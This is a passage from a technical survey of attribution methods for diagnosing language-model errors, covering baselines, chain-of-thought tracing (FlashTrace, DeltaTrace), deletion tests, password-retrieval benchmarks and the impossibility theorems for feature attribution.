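A replacement word that fits the context can also carry the same information as the original. One of Zhao and Shan's test prompts begins with a flight that landed in Japan and ends with "I was staying in the capital", which should lead the model to predict "Tokyo". If RoBERTa replaced "Japan" with "Tokyo", that prediction might become even more probable, and "Japan" would appear unimportant. Averaging over several different replacements reduces this risk.

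The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to replace tokens with words that fit the context. Zhao and Shan got worse results with random words, even when they matched the part of speech. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps and found no measurable benefit over a fixed value such as an empty string. These results are compatible because random words add misleading information, while an empty string doesn't. Together they suggest that avoiding bad replacements matters more than finding good ones.

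### The starting point of integrated gradients

An analyst using integrated gradients must make the same choice for the reference input where the path starts. The usual reference is zero embeddings, but the analyst can also use padding or mask tokens, or average the scores from many references.

Whatever the starting point, almost every point on a straight line between two embeddings, such as those of "house" and "halls", lies between words. Discretized integrated gradients instead follows a bent path that stays close to the embeddings of real words, perhaps by way of "hall". But each token follows its own path, so the points along the way are strings of unrelated words, which are unfamiliar as text even though each word is familiar. The steps are also larger and less even, which makes the integral harder to approximate.

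Sequential integrated gradients changes one token at a time and keeps the others at their actual embeddings. The integral along that path, summed over the entries of the embedding, is exactly

F(x) − F(x with the reference in place of token i).

This is the leave-one-out score with the same reference. Before any rescaling, the method therefore uses many gradient calculations to approximate a number that one extra forward pass gives exactly. It also has the same trouble with repeated facts as leave-one-out.

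### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods put the model in a situation that ordinary text would not produce. The usual objection is that the change in output may then reflect how the model handles strange inputs, not what the removed token did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns this objection into two conditions for a faithful score:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input.
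- **Validity:** the change is of a kind that the model met in training.

Gradients fail the agreement condition because they describe only very small changes. Leave-one-out meets this condition for single removals because its score is the measured effect of removing the token. However, leave-one-out fails the validity condition when the model never learned what the replacement means.

The paper's answer is to train its model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, so masked tokens are a normal part of its input. This works only for models trained this way, so it can't help diagnose an error by Qwen3. An existing model can be fine-tuned to accept gaps, but Zhao and Shan object that the scores from an earlier method that did this might describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

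A model trained to fill gaps treats a mask as an unknown word, so even a mask it saw in training may not be equivalent to removing the word. If a mask covers "not" in "You are not allowed to use any commas", the word "any" still suggests a prohibition, and the model may recover the meaning. "Not" would then get a low score because it was easy to guess, although the rule depends on it.

Deiseroth and colleagues reply that AtMan avoids the problem because it changes only attention scores and leaves the content of the tokens alone. That doesn't satisfy the validity condition, because the model was never trained with one token's raw attention scores reduced to a tenth of their value in every layer. Removing whole sentences addresses the problem better, because the remaining text is usually still ordinary, but it can't identify which word mattered.

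The seriousness of the objection depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Running the model without a sentence is enough to show whether deleting it makes the error disappear, even if the shortened prompt is unusual. But a single reference input is weak evidence that a word led the model to write the comma in the original answer. A token whose score keeps the same sign under deletion, an attention mask and several fitting replacements is a much better candidate than one that stands out only against a baseline of zeros.

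## Errors that spread over long outputs

The comma after "halls" is a single token, so one logit difference describes the choice. Many errors involve more tokens, such as a false sentence, a tool call with the wrong date, or a wrong conclusion after thousands of tokens of reasoning. To attribute such an error, the analyst needs a number that covers many tokens and a way to follow influence through text that the model wrote itself.

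### A score for a whole passage

Early work mostly avoided the difficulty. According to *TextGenSHAP* (2023), many studies treated text generation as classification of the first token, and contrastive explanations covered only single tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes an attribution library, defines the quantity that later methods also use. For a prompt x and a target span y, it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the span's tokens:

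F = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong calendar entry, and the three tokens of its tool call had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. F is the natural logarithm of their product, about −1.53. If masking an email in the context lowers the last probability to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, F falls to −3.32, so the email's score is the difference, 1.79.

In every run, the model only rescores the same span of text. If the span is a 2,000-token solution with one wrong number, F mostly measures how well the context predicts the other 1,999 tokens. To explain the error, an analyst should therefore keep the span narrow.

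### Comparing two continuations

A contrast needs a second passage z, the foil passage, which the model could have written instead. The quantity to explain is then

F(y) − F(z) = log [p(y | x) / p(z | x)].

At the first token where the passages differ, their log-probabilities differ by Δℓ. After that token the contexts differ and the softmax denominators no longer cancel, so the analyst has to use log-probabilities and run the model once on each passage. Only tokens that both runs share can get a contrastive score, because a word that appears only in the wrong passage has no counterpart in the foil passage.

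Length causes a further problem, because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose the wrong sentence has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and the right one has eight, each with a probability of 0.6. Their log probabilities sum to −2.77 and −4.09, which makes the wrong sentence seem 3.7 times as likely as the right one. But the right sentence has the higher average per token, −0.51 compared with −0.69.

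Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define their score for a reasoning step as a sum but then use the average to correct for length. In a contrast, neither choice is neutral:

- If a context token raises the log-probability of every token in both sentences by 0.1, its contrastive score is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 with sums and 0 with averages.
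- If it raises the log-probability of one word in each sentence by 1, its score is 0 with sums and 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 with averages.

The simplest precaution is to choose a foil passage of about the same length and wording as the target.

### Why the scores stop at the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the answer usually follows from the last few lines of reasoning, so attribution methods give those lines most of the credit and the prompt little. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this absorption in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B's answers on a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%.

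They also ranked the prompt tokens separately and measured how much of the relevant evidence appeared in the top 10%. This recovery rate fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned first. Ignoring the reasoning tokens is not enough, because the prompt tokens are also ranked poorly. But the pilot study used only one example.

Nguyen found substantial absorption even in answers of at most 16 tokens, where the model's own earlier tokens held 29% of the total absolute score, compared with 25% for the question. This can mislead an analyst investigating an invented fact in a summary, who may see high scores on the summary's preceding words and conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Scoring only the prompt, with the model's own words held fixed, measures the document's direct influence but misses its influence through those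 words.

### A misread price

Suppose a prompt reads: "Tickets cost £15 each. The hall takes a deposit of £50. How much do 3 tickets cost?" The model answers in three steps:

1. "Each ticket costs £50."
2. "3 × £50 = £150."
3. "The answer is £150."

The error is in step 1, where the model mistook the deposit for the price. The table gives invented attribution scores for each step, scaled to add up to 1.

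| Step explained | "15" | "50" | "3" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Attributing the final answer assigns 0.9 to the reasoning and 0.1 to "3", the only number in the prompt that the model used correctly. It assigns 0 to "50", which the model misread.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the influence back along every path, multiplying the scores on the way. Three paths lead from "50" to step 3. The path through step 1 contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the path through step 2 contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the path through both contributes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384. The total is about 0.54. With all the scores in a matrix A, the totals for every pair of tokens are

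A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text.

An analyst can also stop after a fixed number of hops, each of which passes the reasoning's share back one stage.

| Score for step 3 | Direct | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| "15" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "3" | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Left on the reasoning | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0 |

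After one hop, "3" still ranks first, and "50" overtakes it only after two. If the analyst knew that the first error was in step 1, attributing that step would give "50" its 0.8 immediately. Tracing is most useful when the analyst knows only that the conclusion is wrong.

Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over methods that add up direct scores. To limit computation, they work with sentences instead of tokens.

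### FlashTrace

Tracing token by token takes a separate attribution for every reasoning token. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, scores a whole span in one pass. It builds on Information Flow Routes (IFR), a method that measures how much a token's contribution z adds to a hidden state h:

score = max(0, ‖h‖ − ‖h − z‖), where ‖ ‖ is the sum of absolute values.

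FlashTrace adds up the hidden states of all the tokens in the span and measures how much each source token contributes to the total. An attention head multiplies a source token's content v by a different weight at each position, but v stays the same, so FlashTrace can add the weights first and multiply once. For example, if v is (2, −1) and three positions in the span attend to it with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, its contribution is 0.8 · v = (1.6, −0.8). If the summed hidden state is (4, −1), its size, measured as the sum of absolute values, is 5. Subtracting the contribution leaves (2.4, −0.2), which has a size of 2.6, so the token's score is the decrease of 2.4.

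In each hop, FlashTrace makes the reasoning the new target and weights each reasoning token by its score from the previous pass. It multiplies the resulting prompt scores by the share left on the reasoning, much as in the table for the ticket example, and adds them to the earlier prompt scores.

FlashTrace saves the most time on long spans. With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token span, it took under 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes, a speed-up of more than 130 times. On 4,096-token prompts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP only 2.6.

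Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace with one hop on answers from Qwen3-8B. They used the RULER benchmark, which hides relevant sentences among distracting text, so the correct evidence is known. The table shows some of the recovery rates.

| | FlashTrace | IFR | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving values for 2 keys | 48% | 47% | 22% |
| Retrieving values for 8 keys | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Variable assignments, 2 hops | 70% | 14% | 21% |
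| Variable assignments, 10 hops | 51% | 16% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 27% | 19% |

FlashTrace's large lead on variable assignments disappeared in a second evaluation. Liang and colleagues reran these tasks and ranked only the passage tokens, which may have removed competition from tokens in the question and formatting. For two-hop chains, the top 10% of passage tokens contained 83% of the evidence when ranked by AttnLRP, 81% by IFR, and 72% by FlashTrace run with three hops.

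MATH and MorehopQA, whose questions need at least three reasoning steps, don't mark which tokens are evidence, so Pan and colleagues masked the prompt's tokens in order of score and averaged the probability the model still assigned to the original response. A lower average is better, because masking important tokens should quickly make the response improbable. Liang and colleagues later ran their method, DeltaTrace, on the same examples.

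| | MATH | MorehopQA |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| IFR | 0.354 | 0.146 |
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.128 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.232 | 0.070 |

FlashTrace barely beat IFR on MATH. Its advantage was clearer on MorehopQA, but it did not come from the hops. FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. On a stricter measure, which also compares the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects, one hop improved the result only from 0.209 to 0.205. The paper says that one hop "significantly improves faithfulness", but these figures indicate that the advantage came from scoring the whole span. Pan and colleagues did not report the same comparison for variable assignments, where tracing should matter more.

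A version of IFR that traced every reasoning token separately did slightly better on MorehopQA, at 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. On 133 programming exercises, FlashTrace scored 0.013, while IFR, averaged over the tokens of the code, scored 0.707. The two methods were close on the other tasks, so this large gap needs an explanation, which the paper doesn't give.

Most of these tests used only correct answers, on the grounds that the reasoning behind a wrong answer is probably flawed. When Pan and colleagues included wrong answers on HotpotQA, FlashTrace still outperformed the other methods, but they did not report separate results for the wrong answers. They also warn that FlashTrace can miss evidence spread thinly over many tokens and give too much credit to formatting and connecting words. Its scores are also unsigned, so they don't show whether a token made the output more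 or less likely.

DeltaTrace gives signed scores. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a masked one, and replaces each derivative in the backward pass with the average slope between the two runs. For the saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂), the sum rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5 and each input gets 0.5. When the span is the complete response, DeltaTrace needs no hops, because the reasoning is part of the span being explained and only the prompt can receive scores.

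### Strength and consistency

Long reasoning also raises the question of which of its parts affected the answer. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, split reasoning into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They use integrated gradients to attribute the correct answer to each token, then combine the scores of a segment's N tokens into two measures:

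strength = Σ |IG| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ |IG|

A segment with token scores of 3, −1, 2 and −2 has a strength of 8 / 2 = 4 and a consistency of 2 / 8 = 0.25. A segment with four scores of 2 has the same strength but a consistency of 1, because all its scores have the same sign. Wang and colleagues found that very consistent segments often just restate a conclusion, while mixed ones tend to weigh and correct ideas.

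In both correct and incorrect solutions, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues then trained models only on segments with high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.8% after training on the full reasoning, and its outputs were 18% shorter. Filtering by strength alone gave the same accuracy, so the consistency limit only shortened the outputs. The gains were mostly smaller when the models sampled their answers instead of using greedy decoding.

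Better training results are only indirect evidence that the scores are faithful. For error diagnosis, a strong segment with uniformly negative scores would be an obvious place to look, since it pushes the model away from the correct answer. Wang and colleagues excluded such segments from training and did not test whether they contain the first error.

They prefer integrated gradients to removing segments because later text can stand in for a removed step, as step 2 would for step 1 in the ticket solution. But integrated gradients also work on a fixed text, so they can trace how step 1 affects the model's reading of step 2, not how it led the model to write step 2.

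Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, removes each step in turn and measures the effect on every later step, not just on the answer. In the example, removing "Each ticket costs £50" should make "3 × £50" much less probable, even if the answer stays the same. One run per removed step is enough to fill in the whole table of influences.

### Reasoning about images

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) extended tracing to models that take images as input. Its method, VTRACE, adds up all paths through the reasoning, then rescales the scores of image and text tokens according to how much masking each kind lowers the response's probability. In one example, an officer's cap, the relevant part of the picture, ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st when the method followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when it added up all paths.

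Tracing made a large difference here, unlike in the FlashTrace comparison. Without it, the average remaining probability in the deletion test rose from 0.187 to 0.273. In Yuan and colleagues' separate results for wrong answers, VTRACE scored 0.176, compared with 0.200 for the best other method, so its advantage was not limited to correct answers.

### Errors with no first token

None of these methods yet gives a contrastive account of an error that builds up gradually. Suppose a study finds that coffee drinkers have fewer heart attacks but states that it cannot establish the cause. A model summarizing the study first writes that coffee "is linked to" fewer heart attacks, then that it "lowers the risk", and finally that patients should drink more of it. Each claim is only a little stronger than the one before, and correcting any one of them might not stop the drift. Tan and colleagues would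 exclude this failure, because their rule requires that replacing a single token correct the output.

Tracing back from the final advice would not provide the contrast with a careful summary. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero before following paths, because multiplying negative scores along a chain makes totals unstable and lets effects cancel. In that contrast, the study's warning should have a negative score, so this step would remove the evidence the model failed to use. FlashTrace and VTRACE also keep only positive contributions.

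DeltaTrace keeps the signs of its scores, but it compares two versions of the prompt for one response, not two responses. An analyst could subtract its scores for a careful summary from its scores for the misleading one. Liang and colleagues did not test this, and the result would depend on the careful summary the analyst wrote.

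## Testing whether the highlighted tokens caused the error

If "Shakespearean" has the highest positive score for the comma after "halls", masking that word should weaken the model's preference for the comma more than masking any other word. An analyst can test this by running the model again with each word masked in turn. Researchers call this a deletion test, and most of the evidence for the faithfulness of attribution methods comes from some version of it.

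### How a deletion test produces a number

The analyst ranks the context tokens by score, masks the top few, and measures how far the output changes. Any single cutoff would be arbitrary, so researchers often try several and combine the results into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Liu and colleagues mask the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and compute

AOPC = Σ ½ · (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) · (Δᵢ + Δᵢ₊₁),

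where kᵢ is the fraction of tokens masked and Δᵢ is the resulting change in the target's log-probability. If the three changes are −4, −6 and −8, the AOPC is ½ · 0.05 · (−10) + ½ · 0.10 · (−14) = −0.95. A more negative value means that the masked tokens mattered more.

The analyst can also keep only the top-scored tokens instead of removing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the usual names for the two measures, comprehensiveness for the drop when the top tokens are removed and sufficiency for the drop when only they are kept. The two can give different results. For example, if a set of notes gives the wrong year twice, either mention is enough to cause the error, so removing only one doesn't fix it.

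Some common conventions are poorly suited to diagnosing errors. Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores. With contrastive scores, this would place a word that strongly opposed the error near the top, even though masking it would make the error more likely. They also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so the curve would not show that increase. An analyst who wants to know which tokens supported an error should mask only those with positive scores and keep the curve's original values.

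### Sixty real failures

Tan and colleagues ran a simpler test on 60 failures chosen at random from their four benchmarks. They masked the top-ranked tokens and counted how many they had to mask before the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

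These are small numbers, especially for the GAIA2 failures, where prompts average about 12,400 tokens. But the comparison doesn't include a random ranking, and if masking any two tokens often displaces the wrong output token, an average of 1.7 means much less. Masking each token in turn on the short prompts would also have shown how often masking just one was enough.

The gradient method may have been at a disadvantage because it appears to use the gradient norm. The norm has no sign, so the method would have masked some tokens that were making the error less likely. Gradient × input, which has a sign, would have been a fairer comparison. The two relevance methods differ by only 0.3 tokens, and Tan and colleagues treat them as about equal.

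Each row of this table is for a different masked token, and the logits are invented. The last column is called the "fix rate", but that name is too strong, because the wrong token can lose first place to another wrong token.

| Masked | "," | " and" | " of" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | the comma comes first |
| Token A | 9.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 | the comma loses first place |
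| Token B | 9.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | the foil also passes the comma |
| Token C | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.0 | the foil comes first |

All three masks count as fixes in the test, but masking token A leaves the comma more probable than " and", so it does not even reverse the preference that the attribution was supposed to explain. Masking "halls" itself might well reverse that preference, because the phrase would then lack a noun and a comma would no longer fit. A stricter test would require the foil to be the most probable next token. An even stricter test would let the model finish the itinerary and then check it for commas.

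Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated the scores were. The ten highest-scoring ordinary tokens held 52% of the total for AttnLRP, 51% for CP-LRP and 44% for gradients. Concentration makes a map easier to read but doesn't show that the highlighted tokens caused the error, since a map that put its entire score on one random word would be more concentrated than any of these.

### What the methods highlight for the comma

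For the comma after "halls", the gradient method gives its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". AttnLRP and CP-LRP give more weight to "not allowed" and "commas", and AttnLRP's map is more sharply focused than CP-LRP's. Tan and colleagues conclude that the gradient map is less faithful here because it highlights mostly irrelevant words and misses the rule the model broke.

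That is a judgment of plausibility. The rule explains why the comma is wrong, not why the model wrote it. "Shakespearean" could easily have contributed, since an ornate opening phrase in that style usually ends in a comma.

The paper's two accounts of this example are also hard to reconcile. The main text uses it to illustrate a model giving too little weight to a relevant word, because "commas" gets no negative relevance in Qwen3-0.6B but clearly does in Qwen3-4B. The appendix cites the high importance AttnLRP gives to "commas" in the same prompt as a strength of the method. Both could be true if the word's score is positive, meaning that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. The problem would then be that the word had the opposite of its intended effect, which is worse than having too little effect.

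Masking "commas" alone would help to show how the word affected the error. If Δℓ falls, the word supported the error. If Δℓ rises, the word opposed the error, but too weakly. If Δℓ hardly changes, the model made little use of the word. Tan and colleagues don't report this test for this prompt. Their 60-failure test wouldn't settle the question either, because masking the tokens that pushed towards an error can't confirm that some other token should have pushed harder against it.

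### Scores that ignore the target

Liu and colleagues ran a larger deletion test on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which requires using the whole passage. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation from German. The target was the correct word in both datasets, and they replaced the masked tokens with zero vectors. This table averages the AOPC values over the six models and leaves out the minus signs, so higher is better.

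| | Uses the target? | LAMBADA | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Gradient × input (unsigned) | yes | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Semantic Scope | yes | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| Temperature Scope | no | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| Fisher Scope | no | 1.53 | 1.17 |

The test measures the probability of one particular word, yet two methods that don't use that word did as well as those that do. Fisher Scope explains the model's whole distribution over next tokens, and Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. There were exceptions, such as translation with Gemma-3 4B, where Temperature Scope scored only 0.99 and gradient × input scored 1.17. Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to what caused a prediction than influence on one logit.

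A formula in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests why this can happen. When someone deletes a piece of text, the change in the quantity being explained is

‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v),

where Δz is the movement of the model's output and v is the direction that matters for the target. The length of v is the same for every deletion. If some tokens move the output a hundred times as far as others, while the cosine only varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the size of the movement mostly settles the ranking and the target hardly matters.

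Size is not always such a good guide. When *Surrogate Fidelity* compared models, the size of the movement in one model explained about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions for sentences in a passage. With the system prompt included, the figure fell to 11%. System prompts consist largely of instructions, which analysts often need to examine after an error.

The AOPC values also seem too large to reflect only missing evidence. If the fractions enter the formula as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, an AOPC of −1.5 means the log-probability falls by an average of 10, which makes the target about 22,000 times less probable. The zero vectors themselves may be disrupting the model's output. A target-blind method would find the tokens that disrupt the whole output when they are replaced with zeros.

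This test measures an effect that contrastive scores are designed to leave out, so its results don't show that contrast is unnecessary. Deleting "from" in "Can you stop the dog from" would make "barking" much less probable. A test based on that probability would therefore penalize a contrastive map for giving "from" a score near zero, even though "from" does little to favor "barking" over "crying".

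To test contrastive scores, an analyst has to measure the fall in Δℓ. Target-blind scores should do worse on this test because they don't distinguish tokens that favored the target from tokens that favored the foil. Liu and colleagues did not include a foil. Conti and colleagues came closer with a deletion test on speech translation that counted how often a word switched from feminine to masculine. The AOPC result does show that a method can pass an ordinary deletion test without explaining why the model chose one token over another.

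### A password in a long prompt

Deletion tests don't show which tokens a perfect map would highlight. Zhang and colleagues tried to determine those tokens in advance by hiding a message in irrelevant text. Their prompt has a system instruction, a long passage about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine, and a final question asking for a password. The passage contains the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'." After checking that the model answers correctly, they computed the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system instruction, the message and the question.

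The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the message.

| Hit ratio | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
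| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

ABO, the paper's own method, did best at every length. At 10,000 tokens, the older methods assigned 94% or more of their score to text that was supposedly irrelevant to the answer. Results for a 14-billion-parameter model were very similar.

The decline with length looks worse than it is, because the relevant part stays the same size while the rest grows. AT2 gives an average relevant token about 3 times the score of an average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times at 10,000. But at 10,000 tokens there are over a hundred irrelevant tokens for each relevant one, so their small scores add up to a large share of the total.

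The hit ratio therefore depends heavily on how a method scales its scores. Suppose AT2 gave every relevant token the same score and every irrelevant token one-eighth of that score. Squaring every score would raise the hit ratio at 10,000 tokens from about 6% to about 32%, twice ABO's figure, without changing the ranking. Real scores vary within each group, so squaring might help less in practice. Still, an analyst who reads only the top ten tokens should care more about the ranking than the hit ratio.

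In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checking whether Qwen3-14B could still answer. After they removed half the tokens, accuracy was 79.6% with the gradient norm and 81.7% with ABO. After they removed 95%, it was 10.1% with the gradient norm, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with ABO. This is better evidence for ABO than the hit ratio, and it suggests that even weak methods can identify which half of a long prompt is unnecessary.

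### Do the distractors really have no influence?

The hit ratio counts any score on the Maine passage as a mistake because Zhang and colleagues assume that the passage has no causal influence on the output. They confirmed that the model gives the right answer, but the passage could still affect that answer's probability. For example, it could lower the probability of "Yin" from 99% to 80% without changing the answer. Deleting parts of the passage and measuring the change in probability would have tested the assumption directly.

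A model may also need an input that by itself contains no information about the answer, which statisticians call a suppressor. Suppose a scale shows the combined weight of a parcel and its tray. The tray's weight alone gives no information about the parcel's, but a model needs it to subtract from the total. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods that give suppressors a score, including gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values, and treats this as a fault. It is a fault if the goal is to learn what the answer depends on in the world, but for diagnosing a model, a score on the tray's weight is correct because the model used it.

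The "relevant" labels are also doubtful, because they cover every word of the system instruction and the question, including "the" and "of". The first token of the prompt, where attention sinks usually form, belongs to the system instruction, and the last token, which plain gradients tend to favor, belongs to the question. A method biased toward either token would therefore get credit for highlighting it.

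Pramanik and colleagues used a variant closer to ordinary text. They put a science passage containing the answer after part of an unrelated story, and had two language models mark the words in the passage that supported the answer. Here too, they assumed the story was irrelevant.

### When the test resembles the method

Leave-one-out always picks the best single token in a deletion test that uses the same replacement and the same output, because its score is the result of that test. Its success there is therefore not evidence that the replacement was a sensible stand-in for a missing word. The advantage can disappear when the test removes many tokens together. You and colleagues found that leave-one-out did worse than relevance propagation in such a test.

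Methods that are partly based on masking also get some advantage in masking tests. HETA includes a masking term, and Pramanik and colleagues judged it partly by such tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a different measure of faithfulness, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the reference input. Any method with the completeness property, such as integrated gradients, passes this check by construction. A deletion test is fairer if it replaces tokens with something that none of the methods used. For example, if the scores were computed with zero vectors, the test could use words that another model picks to fit the context.

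The masking tests for HETA use a soft version of deletion that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023 and Zhao and Shan later adapted to text generation. It masks tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, instead of masking a fixed number. One measure keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and the mark is high if the output stays close to the original. The other removes each token with that probability, and the mark is high if the output changes. A further problem, which Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, is that larger scores earn better marks regardless of their order. For example, a map that gives every token a score of 1 keeps the whole prompt in one measure and removes all of it in the other, so it gets a mark of 1 on both, although it contains no information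 about which tokens matter.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the test keeps the same share of the text on average for every method. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.42. After the correction, their gradient method did well when the test removed high-scoring tokens, but no method consistently led when the test kept them.

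They also propose running each test in two ways. In the first, the model recomputes its attention after the masking. In the second, it keeps the attention weights from the original run, so other tokens can't take over the masked token's attention. If a wrong year is mentioned twice, masking one mention might change little in the first version and noticeably more in the second. The first version shows whether removing the token would help, while the second is closer to measuring what the token contributed to the original error.

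### From planted causes to natural errors

A planted message is an easy target for attribution because it is the only source of the answer, it occupies one sentence, and the model retrieves it successfully. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers retrieval and should be extended to reasoning and dialogue.

In the password test, the words a careful reader would use are also the words the model used, so a method that simply highlights sensible words does well. When Qwen3-0.6B writes a forbidden comma, those two sets of words may have little in common. The same method would highlight "commas" whether or not the word had any effect, and the password test would not have revealed this problem.

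A more relevant test would plant the cause of an error. An analyst could take a question that the model answers correctly, add a misleading sentence, and keep only the cases where the answer becomes wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted causes of this kind when they hid malicious instructions in contexts, and ContextCite nearly always found them. But a planted sentence that changes the answer is a strong, isolated cause. Finding it provides little assurance that a method can trace a comma that could come from the style, the opening phrase and a general habit of the model together.

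### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Testing a method on other prompts can't guarantee that its map is right about the next one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular mathematical properties of these methods, completeness and linearity, don't guarantee it either. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two simpler models, its scores are the same weighted sum of the simpler models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties.

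Different models can have the same attribution scores. For example, the saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the average of the same two inputs have the same scores at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference.

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (x₁ + x₂) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients score of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output without x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |

An analyst who sees only the scores and the output can't tell whether removing x₁ would change anything. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem affects any rule that uses only the scores, such as "if a token's score is above 0.4, replacing it will lower the output". If the class of models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks, such a rule can be no better than guessing. In the worst case, it raises false alarms at least as often as it makes correct detections.

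The theorems concern what integrated gradients can guarantee. They don't show that it fails on a particular prompt, and the paper's experiments use tables and images, not text. But they do mean that completeness can't replace a test. They also apply to contrastive attribution, because Δℓ is another model output.

The theorems don't cover several methods, including SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to many altered inputs. They also don't apply to plain gradients when the question concerns only very small changes, since that is what a gradient describes, but changing one word to another is never a very small change. AttnLRP isn't directly covered because its scores don't have to add up to Δℓ. The theorems are about failure, so the fact that they don't cover a method isn't evidence that it works.

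Later work traces the problem to correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual inputs fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this. Two mentions of the same wrong year would then get one joint score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. The proof relies on several equally good models ranking the inputs differently, so it applies more to claims about which inputs matter in a kind of data than to diagnosing one fixed model.

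The theorems do not rule out making the change in question and running the model, because this involves no inference from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such queries do answer questions about a model's behavior. An analyst who wants to know whether "Shakespearean" kept the comma in place can replace it with "formal", "modern" and "plain" in turn and measure Δℓ each time. The results cover only those three replacements in that prompt, so a claim about any other change needs another run.

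## Cost, stability and the choice of method

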